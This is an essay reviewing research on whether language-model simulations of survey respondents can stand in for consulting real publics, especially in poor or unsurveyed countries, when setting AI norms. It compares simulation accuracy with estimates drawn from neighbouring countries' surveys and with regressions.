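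Adding a short set of questions about AI to an existing face-to-face survey would reach people whom none of the online exercises can. Afrobarometer's ninth round, for example, included about 53,000 people. It scores below 0.22 on the most detailed version of the index because the index compares its all-African sample with the world's population. That low score is irrelevant to a developer who wants to know what Malawians think.

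### Publics that nobody will consult in time

Sometimes nobody can ask. A developer may release a model long before interviewers can work freely in Niger or Ethiopia.

Landemore would meet this kind of deadline by starting with an imperfect consultation and improving on it. The big AI companies would first use their chatbots to question hundreds of millions of people and draft a statement of what AI should and shouldn't do. Participants in live online discussions would then revise the draft. Finally, citizens' assemblies in every country, followed by a global one, could ratify, amend or replace it. She admits the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because the companies' users may not be representative. But she argues that constitutions we now accept as legitimate began with exclusions at least as serious. Men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations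 corrected them without declaring them void.

Landemore's argument is hard to extend to a simulated public that stands in for Nigeriens until interviewers can return, because her quick first stage still involves asking real people. Anthropic showed that this can be done fast when its AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week in 2025. Landemore is also wary of relying on models even to summarise what people say, and cites an Economist investigation which found that some models' values are more secular or more individualist than those of any society in the World Values Survey.

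The exclusion of women was also plain to see, so women could point to it and campaign for the vote. A simulated public can hide an exclusion, because a report that includes a figure for Niger gives the impression that Nigeriens had a say. Leaving the figure blank would at least show that nobody had asked them, and it might prompt someone to do so.

A provisional arrangement also doesn't improve by itself. People excluded from democratic constitutions won their place by demanding it, often over generations. Nigeriens would have a hard time making demands of a foreign company about a document they may never have heard of. Anthropic returned to an internally written constitution less than three years after its public experiment, which suggests that even willing companies don't automatically build on a first attempt.

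Still, the reply from urgency is partly right. If consultation really is impossible, it makes no sense to reject a simulation for lacking authority and then rely on the staff's own guess, which nobody in Niger authorised either. The developer should use whichever is more accurate and admit that neither is a consultation.

### If the simulation is only a forecast

The argument from authorisation loses most of its force when a developer publishes a simulated result as a forecast, says how it produced the number and claims no mandate from it. The argument applies again if the developer later defends a contested norm by saying that most Nigeriens support it. Forecasts don't stop people from taking part either, unless they use up money or attention that would have gone to a real consultation. Most of the builders and pollsters Key interviewed insisted that research with real people would never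 go away, but simulation's main attraction is its low price, so there is a real risk that it will take resources from consultation.

Part of the argument from discussion still holds. A forecast can describe what people would say today, but it may be of little use on questions they haven't thought about, including many questions about AI. Fintan Smith, a pollster whom Key interviewed, doubts that a model can handle anything truly new, because the model has nothing to compare it with. Nate Silver, who edits Silver Bulletin, adds that if opinion shifts within a group, a model won't detect the change unless someone reaches people in that group. Ordinary surveys can at least pick up a new opinion once people have formed it.

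Of the arguments for asking people, the demand for correction and accountability holds up best. Forecasters are normally accountable because events can prove them wrong. Shortly before the 2024 American election, Aaru's model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. She lost all four, and anyone could compare the forecast with the result. A forecast of public opinion can't be checked this way in a country where nobody conducts surveys. Only the people it describes could notice an error, so a developer who uses the forecast needs to tell them about it and give them a way to object.

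## How accuracy changes with a country's wealth and presence online

When no survey has asked Nigeriens about a subject, a developer has to judge a forecast of their opinion by how accurately models predict answers in countries that have been surveyed. Across the countries researchers have tested, models tend to be less accurate where people are poorer and fewer of them are online. Critics of simulation often add that models are least accurate in the countries nobody surveys, and that this is because developers had too little text from those places to train on. Both claims are plausible, but there is much less evidence for them.

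### Accuracy in 59 countries

Jian and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. They tested nine open models, which anyone can download and run, on 160 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in all 59 countries they studied. They divided each country's respondents into groups, such as women aged 18 to 24, and kept those with more than ten members. Each model predicted the distribution of answers in all 2,420 groups. They measured a country's accuracy as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and real distributions, averaged over its groups and questions, with each of 11 topics counting equally.

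Average accuracy ranged from 0.538 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.739 for GLM-4-9B. In the same study, the real answers of matching groups in two different countries diverged by an average of 0.478. Qwen2.5-3B's predictions diverged from the real answers by almost as much, an average of 0.462. GLM-4-9B's diverged by an average of 0.261, a little over half the difference between two countries.

To measure how unevenly a model's accuracy is spread, they divide the standard deviation of its 59 country scores (σ) by their mean (μ):

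Eq = σ / μ

A model that simulated every country equally well would score zero on the index. The nine models scored between 0.0286 and 0.0546. These scores look small partly because the index is calculated from accuracy rather than error. GLM-4-9B's accuracy was about 0.80 in its best country and 0.66 in its worst, so its error was about 1.7 times as large in the worst country (0.34 compared with 0.20).

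The choice of model still mattered more than the choice of country. The best and worst models were 0.20 apart on average, while the best and worst countries under any single model were 0.10 to 0.14 apart. GLM-4-9B scored higher on its worst country than seven of the other eight models did on their average country.

Accuracy was higher in Australia, North America and Europe, and lower in Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. Jian and colleagues compared the countries' ranking by accuracy with their rankings on other measures. For most models, accuracy rose significantly with income per person, internet use and innovation. For almost all models, it rose with the quality of government, as measured by World Bank scores for factors such as the rule of law and control of corruption. Accuracy also tended to be higher in individualistic countries and lower where people more readily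 accept hierarchy.

These correlations rarely changed direction when the researchers left out any one topic. Accuracy also differed between countries in a second survey programme. But that check covered only 20 countries, more than half of them European, so it provides little evidence about poor countries.

Powdthavee and Geiger's climate study, with different models and a different survey, points the same way.

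### Iraq, Jordan and the pull of American answers

In the World Values Survey, over 95% of Iraqis said they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. Among respondents simulated with GLM-4-9B, the figure was around 40% for both countries, about 20 points too low for Americans and more than 55 points too low for Iraqis. On more than half of the questions, the simulated Iraqis' answers were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis. Jian and colleagues suggest that models' answers tend to resemble those of people in the countries that feature most in their training text, even when the prompt names a different country.

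A simpler explanation for the Iraqi result is that the model gives cautious, spread-out answers for every country. Such a model would make its largest errors where nearly everybody agrees, and its answers would look more like those of a divided country. On trust in family, the United States is more divided than Iraq. Comparing the simulated Iraqis with real Mexicans or South Koreans would help to show whether the simulated answers are skewed towards American ones in particular.

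Jian and colleagues tested whether countries with more internal variety were harder to simulate and found no consistent link. But they measured how much demographic groups differed from one another, not how much people across the whole country agreed.

When the survey asked people to choose between freedom and security, 70% of Americans chose freedom and 90% of Jordanians chose security. Qwen2.5-72B, answering in English as Jordanians, predicted that 100% would choose freedom. Caution can't explain such an extreme prediction. When the researchers asked in Arabic, the model predicted that 79.2% would choose security. It had evidently learned something about opinion in Jordan, or at least among Arabic speakers, that the English prompt didn't bring out.

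Prompting in the local language doesn't always work so well. The researchers tried it for 27 countries where people mainly speak Arabic, Chinese, English or Spanish. It usually raised accuracy, but the Llama 3 models got worse in Arabic-speaking countries and the smallest Qwen model got worse in Spanish-speaking ones. In four of the eight models tested, the gains went mainly to particular language groups, which replaced one set of favoured countries with another. All four are major languages with a lot of text online, so the results may not carry over to Hausa or Zarma, which many Nigeriens speak.

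### Flattened differences in life satisfaction

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, examined individuals instead of groups. They gave four models the country, age, income, health, education and other details of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of 64 countries. The models then estimated each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

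Among the language models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 had the lowest average error, at 1.57 points, and Gemma 3 had the highest, at 1.80. An ordinary regression had a lower average error of 1.37 points, but it was trained on four-fifths of the real answers, including answers from the same countries. The language models' prompts didn't include those answers.

The models did especially badly at telling countries apart. After accounting for people's circumstances, countries' actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, and Llama's stayed within 0.2. The models missed the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and most of the unusually low satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

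This may be another case of drift towards American answers. But because the United States lies between those extremes, a model that pulled every country towards the world average would produce much the same result.

Life satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, but all four models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere. The part of the models' error that people's circumstances could account for was larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet use. The part specific to each country followed the same pattern for three of the models, but for Claude 3.5 Haiku it was largely unrelated to income or internet use.

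### Kenya and Bangladesh

*What do Bots Eat for Breakfast?* (Lau, Becker and Kibuacha, 2024) compared the answers of 1,012 Kenyans in a telephone survey with those of simulated versions of the same people. The simulations used GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model, each in English and in Swahili. GeoPoll, which published the comparison, sells surveys of real people and recommends its own expertise in the paper, so it has a commercial interest in simulations failing.

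The simulated Kenyans' answers were very inaccurate. Among Kenyans who go online weekly, 14% used a laptop or desktop computer, compared with at least 97% of the simulated users. About 7% of Kenyans named UN agencies among the most effective providers of aid, compared with 69% to 98% in the simulations. Only 8% of Kenyans had received humanitarian aid in the past two years, but GPT-4o mini's figures were 21% in English and 91% in Swahili. Less educated Kenyans were more likely to go without food, but the simulations reproduced this pattern in only four of 12 tests. Neither language was consistently more accurate.

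The telephone survey is an imperfect benchmark, because its response rate was 2.7% and it relied on quotas to match the population. But these limitations could hardly explain gaps of 70 or 80 points.

Lau and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little relevant text, but they acknowledge that they can't show this. Some of their results suggest a different problem. At supper, 93% of real Kenyans ate cereals or other starchy foods, compared with 0% to 4% of simulated ones. Maize meal is Kenya's best-known staple, so the training data probably mentioned it. The models may have misinterpreted the category or mishandled a question that allowed several answers. The Llama model also failed to follow its instructions in Swahili. A quarter of the profiles it was given described manual workers, but none of its simulated respondents gave manual work as their occupation.

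*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) compares written answers from language models and real people in Bangladesh. A sociologist wrote 100 questions on Bangladeshi politics, religion and gender. Seven models answered them as members of particular groups, such as supporters of one of the main parties, Buddhists or women, and real people from those groups answered the same questions. Three Bangladeshi annotators then judged whether each reply answered the question fully.

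About 87% of the human replies passed, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5, the best model, and 37.3% for the worst. The models' replies were also too cheerful, with more words like "harmony" and fewer like "corruption" and "violence". That could mislead a developer who reads simulated interviews to learn what people are unhappy about. But these scores don't measure country-level accuracy, because a model can write a poor essay as a Buddhist and still correctly predict how many Buddhists support a policy.

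Both studies show that models can be badly wrong about poorer countries. Neither study repeated its test in a rich country, so they don't show whether the same models would have done better there.

### Whether newer models close the gap

Most of these models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones might do better. Size alone didn't help in the 59-country study. The Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) was slightly less accurate than the one with 8 billion, and the largest Qwen model was the most uneven of the nine. For Bangladesh, accuracy rose with newer OpenAI models, from 49.4% for GPT-4o to 56.9% for GPT-4.1 and 61.7% for GPT-5. But if accuracy rose equally for rich countries, the gap between them and Bangladesh would be as wide as before.

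Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four more recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 101 questions based on the World Values Survey and 13 pairings of country and language, such as Jordan in Arabic and Kenya in English. First they asked each question in English without mentioning a country. Then they tried several prompts that named one, and measured how much closer the answer moved to that country's real answers:

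gain = distance before naming the country − distance after

Asking GPT-5.4 how someone from the country would answer cut the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.343 to 0.270. This third-person wording worked better than role-play for every model except Claude, for which the two worked about equally well. Naming the country helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India, China and Kenya. GPT-5.4 improved by an average of 0.114 for the three Arabic-speaking countries but only 0.025 for the United States.

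The models' starting answers already resembled British and American opinion, so they had less room to improve there. Larger gains elsewhere don't show that the gap has closed or reversed, because a country can gain the most and still have the largest remaining error. The gains do show that the newer models respond usefully to a country's name, which the older ones often failed to do.

All four models' answers moved furthest in the right direction on religion. The models had more trouble with trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 greatly overstated Indians' trust and missed the high level of trust in China.

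Wedgwood and colleagues also collected only one answer per model for each prompt, so they couldn't check whether a model would reproduce the share of a real population that gives each answer. With the third-person wording, Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of questions. Its refusals were concentrated in Arabic and, to a lesser extent, Russian and Hindi, so answers were missing for some of the people a developer would most want to learn about.

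Newer models sometimes did worse in another large test. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* used eight models to simulate the Global Preference Survey, which measures traits such as patience, risk-taking and trust, in 74 countries and 42 languages. For each country, the researchers checked whether people with higher real scores also tended to have higher simulated ones. Averaged over the models, this was true in 98.7% of countries for risk-taking and 97.3% for patience, but in only 50.7% for trust, which is about what chance would produce.

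GPT-3.5 got the direction right on trust in 63 of the 74 countries, but the newer GPT-4o did so in only 16 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 18. Even a very weak correlation counts as getting the direction right, so this is an easy test. These results are about individual-level accuracy, so they don't show whether newer models predict national averages better.

To find out whether the accuracy gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed, researchers would need to repeat the 59-country comparison with current models and report the error in each country. Until then, a developer can reasonably expect a new model to be more accurate overall, but shouldn't assume it is equally accurate everywhere.

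### Whether missing text is the cause

People in poor countries publish less online, and models learn largely from online text. Jian and colleagues therefore call data scarcity a likely cause of the uneven accuracy. But high-income countries also tend to have more internet users, better government and more individualistic cultures, so correlating accuracy with each of these separately can't show which one matters.

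In an early study, *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, Qu and Wang (2024) had GPT-3.5 simulate how people in six countries would choose between protecting the environment and economic growth. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the real individuals, it scored 0.239 for the United States, 0.024 for Japan and 0.006 for South Africa. Japan is rich and has a great deal of text online, so neither poverty nor a shortage of text can explain its low score. But the study tested one question on a model that is now very old, and such scores also depend on how well the details in the profiles given to the model predict people's answers.

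Adding text and seeing whether accuracy improves tests the explanation more directly. Jian and colleagues did this with versions of Llama 2 that other developers had trained further in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Average accuracy rose slightly for all six language groups. In the Arabic-speaking countries it rose by about 1.6%, with country results ranging from a 3.4% gain in Morocco to a 1.2% loss in Jordan. So more text in the right language helps, though the extra Arabic text may have contained little from or about Jordan.

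Models built for a particular language haven't done better either. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked Jais, an Arabic-focused model, how someone from Egypt, Jordan or Morocco would answer, its answers moved slightly away from the real ones, while those of all four general-purpose models moved closer. Jais is much smaller than the leading models, which could outweigh the benefit of its Arabic training.

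Giving a model facts about the people it is simulating works better. Jian and colleagues added three real survey results from the simulated group to each prompt, choosing questions that shared words with the one they wanted to predict. An Ethiopian profile, for example, might include the percentage of the group who call religion very important. The table shows the results for all nine models, where lower unevenness is better.

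| Model | Accuracy, profile only | Accuracy, with survey facts | Unevenness, profile only | Unevenness, with survey facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.768 | 0.0486 | 0.0255 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.746 | 0.0286 | 0.0223 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.607 | 0.0430 | 0.0252 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.711 | 0.0451 | 0.0265 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.710 | 0.0363 | 0.0223 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.642 | 0.0450 | 0.0385 |
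| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.637 | 0.0546 | 0.0372 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.608 | 0.0446 | 0.0400 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.594 | 0.0526 | 0.0343 |

Eight of the nine models became more accurate, and accuracy became more even in all nine. GLM-4-9B's accuracy improved most for poorer countries. However, the results depended on how the facts were chosen. When Qwen2.5-7B expanded the question before the search, its unevenness rose to 0.0716, perhaps because the model's own assumptions influenced which facts were chosen.

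These results suggest that the models lacked usable information about poorer countries. They don't show that the information was missing from the training text, because a model can fail to apply something it has learned, as Qwen2.5-72B did when asked about Jordan in English. The remedy requires survey answers from the same groups, so it could help in a country where a recent general survey left out the question at hand, but not in one with no survey.

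Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan countries is typically lower than in most other regions. Before this, Claude had rated people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe as about as satisfied as Americans in similar circumstances, or more so. Afterwards it rated them as less satisfied, which reduced its errors but did not eliminate them. Its predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed, although the added sentence was only about Africa. Anyone who corrects a model this way therefore needs to check its predictions for other countries too.

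The same researchers also tested how models generalize from text. They had an OpenAI model write fake research papers claiming that one invented habit makes people more satisfied and another makes them less so. In one version, listening to unicorn voices raised satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion lowered it. The researchers then described people with in-between habits that the papers never mentioned, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles.

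The predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually from one extreme to the other, depending on how closely the wording resembled each invented habit. Swapping the claims reversed the pattern, and papers on unrelated subjects didn't produce it. Claude's predictions shifted too little to rule out chance.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that models rely more on similar wording than on understanding. This could explain why three of the four models exaggerated the benefits of education, which people often write about as a path to a good life. But the experiment involved no real countries, and a person who had read the same papers might also guess that riddling creatures have some effect. The experiment shows how a model could apply ideas from well-documented countries to others, but it does not establish that this causes the larger errors in poor countries.

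Training after the text-reading stage can also reduce accuracy. Developers often make a model a more helpful assistant through preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse replies. When Jian and colleagues applied this to Mistral-7B, average accuracy fell from 0.627 to between 0.533 and 0.579, depending on the method and on whether people or GPT had judged the replies. Accuracy usually fell less when people had judged them. Across the five models they tried, preference training didn't consistently improve accuracy or make it more even. A developer who collected more text from poor countries could therefore lose some of the benefit during preference training.

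Part of the measured error may come from the surveys themselves. Jian and colleagues note that translation can change what a question means and that people may give answers they consider respectable. If these problems are worse in some countries, a model could look less accurate there even if it predicted people's private opinions equally well.

Missing text is probably one cause of the gap, but the prompt's language, later training and the models' tendency to understate differences also contribute to the errors. The evidence doesn't show how much of the gap each one explains.

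### Countries that no survey covers

To estimate accuracy for countries without surveys, researchers can only extend the trend from countries that have them. Most data-poor countries are poor and have relatively few internet users, so the trend suggests that simulations of them will be worse than average. They won't necessarily be the worst of all, because the low scorers that Jian and colleagues name (Egypt, Jordan and Iraq) all have World Values Survey data and are richer than Ethiopia, which is also among the 59 countries.

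The evidence for this trend is also weakest in the countries where a developer would most need it. The only sub-Saharan countries among the 59 are the four in the World Values Survey, and all four are much better documented than Chad or the Central African Republic.

Researchers also sometimes leave out the people who are hardest to simulate. The team that simulated the Global Preference Survey excluded Morocco, partly because the team's translation tool didn't support Moroccan Arabic. It excluded Cambodia because GPT-3.5 had given too many unusable answers in a trial. It also simulated only people who had taken the original survey in their country's most common interview language. The final comparison included nearly everyone from the original samples in Sweden and Brazil, but only 48% in Ghana, 32% in South Africa and 29% in Rwanda. If speakers of less common languages are harder to simulate,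 the published results overstate the models' accuracy in those three countries.

A country may be easier to simulate if it has already been surveyed, because models may have picked up the published results in training. Powdthavee and Geiger couldn't fully rule out this possibility.

Researchers could test this directly by recording a model's predictions shortly before a country's first survey on a subject and comparing them with the results. If the errors were no larger than in similar countries with a long survey record, developers could extend the trend with more confidence. For now, they should treat the average error in surveyed countries as the minimum to expect in a poor country with no survey on the subject.

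## Whether simulations beat estimates made without a language model

If a country has no current survey on a question, its neighbours often do, and the country may have an older survey of its own. A researcher can use these surveys to estimate the country's answers without a language model. Advocates of simulation assume that a developer's only alternative is to rely on its staff's impressions of the country, but a simulation is only worth using if it is more accurate than an estimate from existing surveys.

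The simplest estimate is an average of the real answers in neighbouring countries. A regression goes further: the researcher fits a formula relating surveyed countries' answers to their region and income, then applies it to the country with no survey. It's also possible to bring an old survey up to date:

estimate now = old figure + change among neighbours since then

If 40% of a country agreed with a statement five years ago, and agreement among its neighbours has since risen from 45% to 50%, a reasonable estimate for today is 45%. A simulation that misses by eight percentage points looks useful compared with a guess that misses by 20, but not compared with a neighbour average that misses by five.

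### Simulated Europeans and their neighbours

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) compares simulated answers with estimates made without a language model. It covers 30 countries in the European Social Survey and 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, happiness and religion. Wang took 685 respondents from each country and described each one in a profile of 20 details. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, then answered every question with a number. The main experiment produced 3.5 million simulated answers, and variations on it brought the total to 34.6 million.

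For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between real and simulated averages across the 30 countries. The median correlation across questions was 0.44 for Qwen, the better model, when it answered as the respondent. Estimating each country's average from the other countries in its region gave 0.55, and a regression on region and income per person gave 0.62.

The gap was much wider for the level of opinion. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the simulation's median error was 0.180, compared with 0.056 for the neighbour average and 0.052 for the regression. On a trust question scored from 0 to 10, those errors equal 1.8 points for the simulation and less than 0.6 for the other two methods. The neighbour average was closer than the simulation on 41 of the 42 questions. Qwen's answers were too high on average in every country, and the differences it produced between countries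 were only 28% as wide as the real ones.

On each question, most of this error was the same for every country. Wang's checks imply that removing this constant offset would cut the simulation's median error by about 64%, to roughly 0.064, which would nearly match the neighbour average. But a researcher needs real answers from other countries to calculate the offset, and could average those answers without running a simulation.

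### What the country label contributes

Wang also tested which parts of the prompt helped the model rank countries. A profile with only gender, age and year of birth gave a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone did just as well. Adding more personal details did not consistently improve the ranking, and information about politics, education, work and income tended to make it worse.

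Wang therefore describes the country label as a country-level assumption, a single expectation that the model attaches to the country's name and doesn't revise when the prompt gives more detail about the respondent. The expectation might come from published survey results, online discussion or national stereotypes, and the experiment can't distinguish between these sources. For a developer who wants a national average, thousands of detailed profiles may therefore work no better than a prompt that just names the country.

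To check that the model was using the name, Wang gave every profile a wrong country and left everything else unchanged, so that a German's profile might say she lived in Portugal. On questions with ordinary scales, the median correlation with respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The wrong name did worse than no name, so it must have influenced the answers. (The profiles did fairly well without a name because details such as education categories partly give the country away. A simple classifier could identify the country from them 28.7% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing.)

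However, the wrong country name didn't reliably produce that country's answers. The simulation's correlation with them was barely higher than 0.34. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea of an assumption that personal details don't change. The name worked well alone, but the other details in a full profile seem to have interfered with it.

The model also ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, ten of which had reversed scales. One asked whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, on a scale from 1 to 5 where low numbers mean agreement. Survey respondents see a card that explains the numbers, but the prompt gave only the range. On this question, the model's estimates had a correlation of −0.82 with the real country averages, which suggests that it ordered countries roughly correctly by tolerance but used high numbers for agreement.

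Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions by stating in words what the ends of each scale meant. Reversed questions were no longer at a disadvantage, and the same was true with Llama. Qwen's median correlation on these questions rose from about 0.32 to 0.65.

That result makes the comparison with neighbours less decisive, because the neighbour average beat a simulation that used bare numbers. With a better prompt, the simulation might rank countries as well as the neighbour average does, but it would still have to reduce its much larger error in levels.

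Individual-level accuracy was close to zero in every version of Wang's main experiment. Within countries, the median correlation between real and simulated answers never exceeded 0.028, while a regression on five personal details reached 0.210. When Wang repeated a run, about 95% of the variation among simulated people in the same country was random. Explaining the scales raised the correlation on the 22 questions from 0.010 to 0.079, which is still very low.

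### A lookup table for 63 countries

Wang's models were small and the countries mostly European. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used some stronger models and a wider range of countries. It put 16 World Values Survey questions to four models, simulating about 100 respondents per question from 63 countries.

The main baseline was a demographic lookup table, built from half of the survey's real respondents and tested on people from the other half. To predict a young Kenyan graduate's answer, the table returns the most common answer among Kenyans of the same age group and education level. If it contains fewer than 20 such people, it returns the most common answer in Kenya.

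The table below shows the share of answers that each method predicted exactly. For the second column of figures, the models gave every option a probability, and Chen and colleagues scored the most likely one. The last column shows the average size of the error for single answers, in points on the answer scale.

| Method | Exact, single answer | Exact, likeliest option | Average error, single answer |
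|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 26.9% | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.6% | 27.7% | 1.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 18.2% | 2.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 26.7% | 1.83 |
| Demographic lookup | 38.8% | 38.8% | 1.74 |

(Haiku failed to give usable probabilities 40% of the time and the small Llama model 85% of the time, so their figures for the likeliest option cover only part of the sample.)

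When the models gave single answers, they were 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the lookup table. This is partly because the table always gives the most common answer, which is the best strategy for exact matches, while a simulated person might give a plausible but less common one. Scoring each model's most likely option reduces this problem, but Sonnet was still 11 points less accurate than the table. However, most of the questions used a ten-point scale, and when the scoring took near misses into account, Sonnet's average error was only about 6% larger than the table's.

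On an American survey, the best language models scored about 59%, roughly the same as a lookup table, while a logistic regression scored 62%. A regression also beat the language models in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' life-satisfaction study. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), the best of 37 models scored 0.81 for realism, about the same as a statistical model fitted to other respondents (0.82).

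These are mainly tests of individuals, so they don't settle how well a model estimates a national average. When Chen and colleagues asked models for probabilities, the more reliable ones reproduced the overall spread of answers fairly well, but that spread combined answers from all 63 countries.

The simulations also exaggerated differences between groups. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the share of real respondents who chose the high end of the scale varied by less than five percentage points across education levels. Among Sonnet's simulated respondents, it varied by 74 points. A developer relying on that result would wrongly conclude that views on this question differ sharply by education.

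This result and Wang's finding that simulated countries are too similar can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose everybody in one simulated group answers 5 out of 10 and everybody in another answers 6. Their averages differ by one point, but the share answering above 5 differs by 100 percentage points. A model that gives nearly everybody in a group the same answer can therefore understate differences in averages while exaggerating differences in shares.

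### Better results from newer models

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) found higher individual-level accuracy in a survey about AI at work in the 27 European Union countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6's simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.35 to 0.40. These correlations aren't directly comparable with Wang's 0.028, because they include differences between countries and the profiles contained relevant details such as people's exposure to AI at work. A random forest, a statistical method that averages many decision trees, reached 0.50 to 0.54 after learning from other respondents' answers.

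All four language models underestimated Europeans' support for specific workplace uses of AI, such as recruitment, monitoring and automated dismissal, by between 0.26 and 0.69 points on a four-point scale. The statistical models got the average almost exactly right. Anyone who uses simulated opinion to write AI norms could therefore misjudge what the public supports.

One language model did beat the statistical methods at reproducing the variety of people's answers. GPT-4.1 mini's answers about AI in general had 85% of the real spread, compared with about half for the statistical models. The reason lies in how the total variation in answers (Y) divides up, given what the researcher knows about people (X):

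Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Survey answers vary both between different kinds of people and among people of the same kind. A regression predicts only the average answer for each kind of person, so its predictions leave out the variation among people of the same kind. A researcher can restore that variation by adding random errors of the size the regression usually makes, so the omission gives simulation little advantage.

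The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026), which tested how well language models predict the difference between a demographic group, such as women or people in a certain age band, and its country as a whole. Imam gave the models the real national result and asked for the group's result. He compared their answers with those of a demographic statistical model, which took the national result and added the group's typical difference from the national figure on earlier questions.

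The statistical model got the direction right for 76.8% of the 382 group differences that were too large to be sampling noise. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got 79.3% to 82.9% right, depending on the model and prompt. A prediction of no difference counted as half right. Matching the real results would have required moving 6.1% to 6.2% of Claude's predicted answers to another option, compared with 6.8% of the statistical model's.

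Claude's lead was smaller against estimates made by updating an old survey. On 2,145 results from later surveys, most of them for questions asked before, Claude's errors were 3.7% to 3.9%. Taking the last published gap between each group and the national figure, and adding it to the new national figure, gave an error of 4.1%. The demographic model's error was 5.0%. Claude may also have seen some of the published results in training.

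Imam, who founded a company that sells a competing model, had no obvious commercial reason to favor Claude. The company's model did about as well as Claude on the opinion surveys but was less accurate on new questions. On a study of attitudes to migration, it had a larger error (5.1%) than using the national result for every group (4.2%).

### Why the studies disagree

Model capability probably explains part of the difference, since Claude Opus 5.5 is far more capable than the small models Wang tested. But more capable models don't always simulate respondents more accurately. In the World Values Survey test, Llama 70B gave slightly more accurate single answers than Sonnet, and both were much less accurate than the lookup table.

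Wang's task was also much harder than Imam's. Wang's models received no survey results and had to estimate the level of opinion themselves, and they failed most clearly at this. Imam gave the models the national level, so they only had to adjust it slightly. Similarly, the best model in Powdthavee and Geiger's climate study matched regressions only when its prompt included a real survey figure from the same country.

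The comparison methods also had different information. The lookup table used answers to the same questions from tens of thousands of people in the same countries. Imam's statistical model did not use the content of a question. If young Swedes had typically differed from other Swedes in a certain way on four-option questions, it predicted the same difference for a new four-option question, whether that question was about pensions or climate change. Claude could read the question, which gave it an advantage that a better statistical model might have reduced.

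Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating Wang's 42 questions with Claude Opus 5.5, first giving it only the country's name and then giving it the neighbours' real averages. The second version would test a more promising use of language models, predicting how a country is likely to differ from its neighbours. Imam's results suggest that a strong model might improve on the neighbour average this way, but none of these studies tried it.

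### When the neighbours have no survey either

The accuracy of a simple estimate is limited by the surveys it draws on. Israel was the only country in Wang's data without others in its regional group, and leaving it out raised the regression's median correlation from 0.62 to 0.67. The simulation improved by about the same amount, so Israel was hard to estimate with either method. But Israel is a single, fairly rich and well-documented country, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen in a whole region with few surveys.

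Whether an African country's neighbours have been surveyed depends on the question. Afrobarometer's latest completed round covered 38 countries, so a researcher estimating Nigeriens' answers to one of its questions could draw on many African countries. For a question that only the World Values Survey asked, the researcher would have just four sub-Saharan countries, of which only Nigeria borders Niger. An average of the four might be a poor guide to Niger, and Wang's results for Europe are no reason to expect an error as low as 0.056.

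A demographic lookup table needs real answers from the country in question, so it can't be built for an unsurveyed one. Without those answers, the table that Chen and colleagues used would fall back on the most common answer among respondents everywhere. Its lead of 14 to 22 points therefore shows what a developer could gain by using an existing survey instead of a simulation, but it doesn't apply where no survey exists.

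A regression can produce estimates for almost any country, since it may need only the country's region and income. But in the climate study, the researchers tested their regressions on a random fifth of countries, many of which probably had neighbours among the countries used to fit them. Predicting opinion in a poor region from data on richer ones is harder because the relationship between income and opinion may change, as it does for life satisfaction. Language models missed that change too, so simulation doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

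A new question about AI may not have been surveyed in any comparable country. Wang accepts that simulation could then help rank countries roughly, provided it has already worked on similar topics elsewhere. A developer could also look at surveys on related subjects, such as trust in institutions, or ask people who know the country well. None of these studies compared simulations with the judgement of local experts, which may be the most realistic alternative for a developer with no data.

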